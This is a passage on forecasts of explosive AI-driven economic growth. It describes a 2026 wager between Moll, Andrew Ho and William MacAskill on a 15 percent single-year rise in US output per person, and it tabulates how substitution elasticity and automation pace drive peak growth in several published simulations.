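In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho bet that US output per person will not rise by 15 percent or more within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. At these odds, each side would break even on average if the chance of such a year were 20 percent, so losing would not show that a side's estimate was unreasonable. The bet also does not distinguish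 growth of 10 to 15 percent from slower growth.

### How much σ matters in each simulation

The table gives the highest growth rate that each simulation reaches in the period shown, and the assumption that does more to determine it.

| Simulation | σ | Pace of automation | Peak growth | Which assumption matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.5 | AI does 4% of workers' tasks by 2030 | 2.4% | Pace |
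| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.5 | 12% by 2030 | 5.4% | Pace |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | 30% by 2030 | 15.4% | Pace, then the supply of capital |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 0.3 | About 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 2.5% by 2075 | Pace until 2075; after that, σ can decide whether growth explodes |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | 0.3 | About 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | Infinite output before 2060, unless some tasks always need people | Pace; growth explodes at any σ |
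| *GATE*, default | 0.61 | AI can do 50–70% of tasks | Above 30% | Pace, which depends on enormous investment |
| *GATE*, with three added obstacles | 0.61 | AI can do 40% of tasks | 12%, and above 30% near full automation | Pace |
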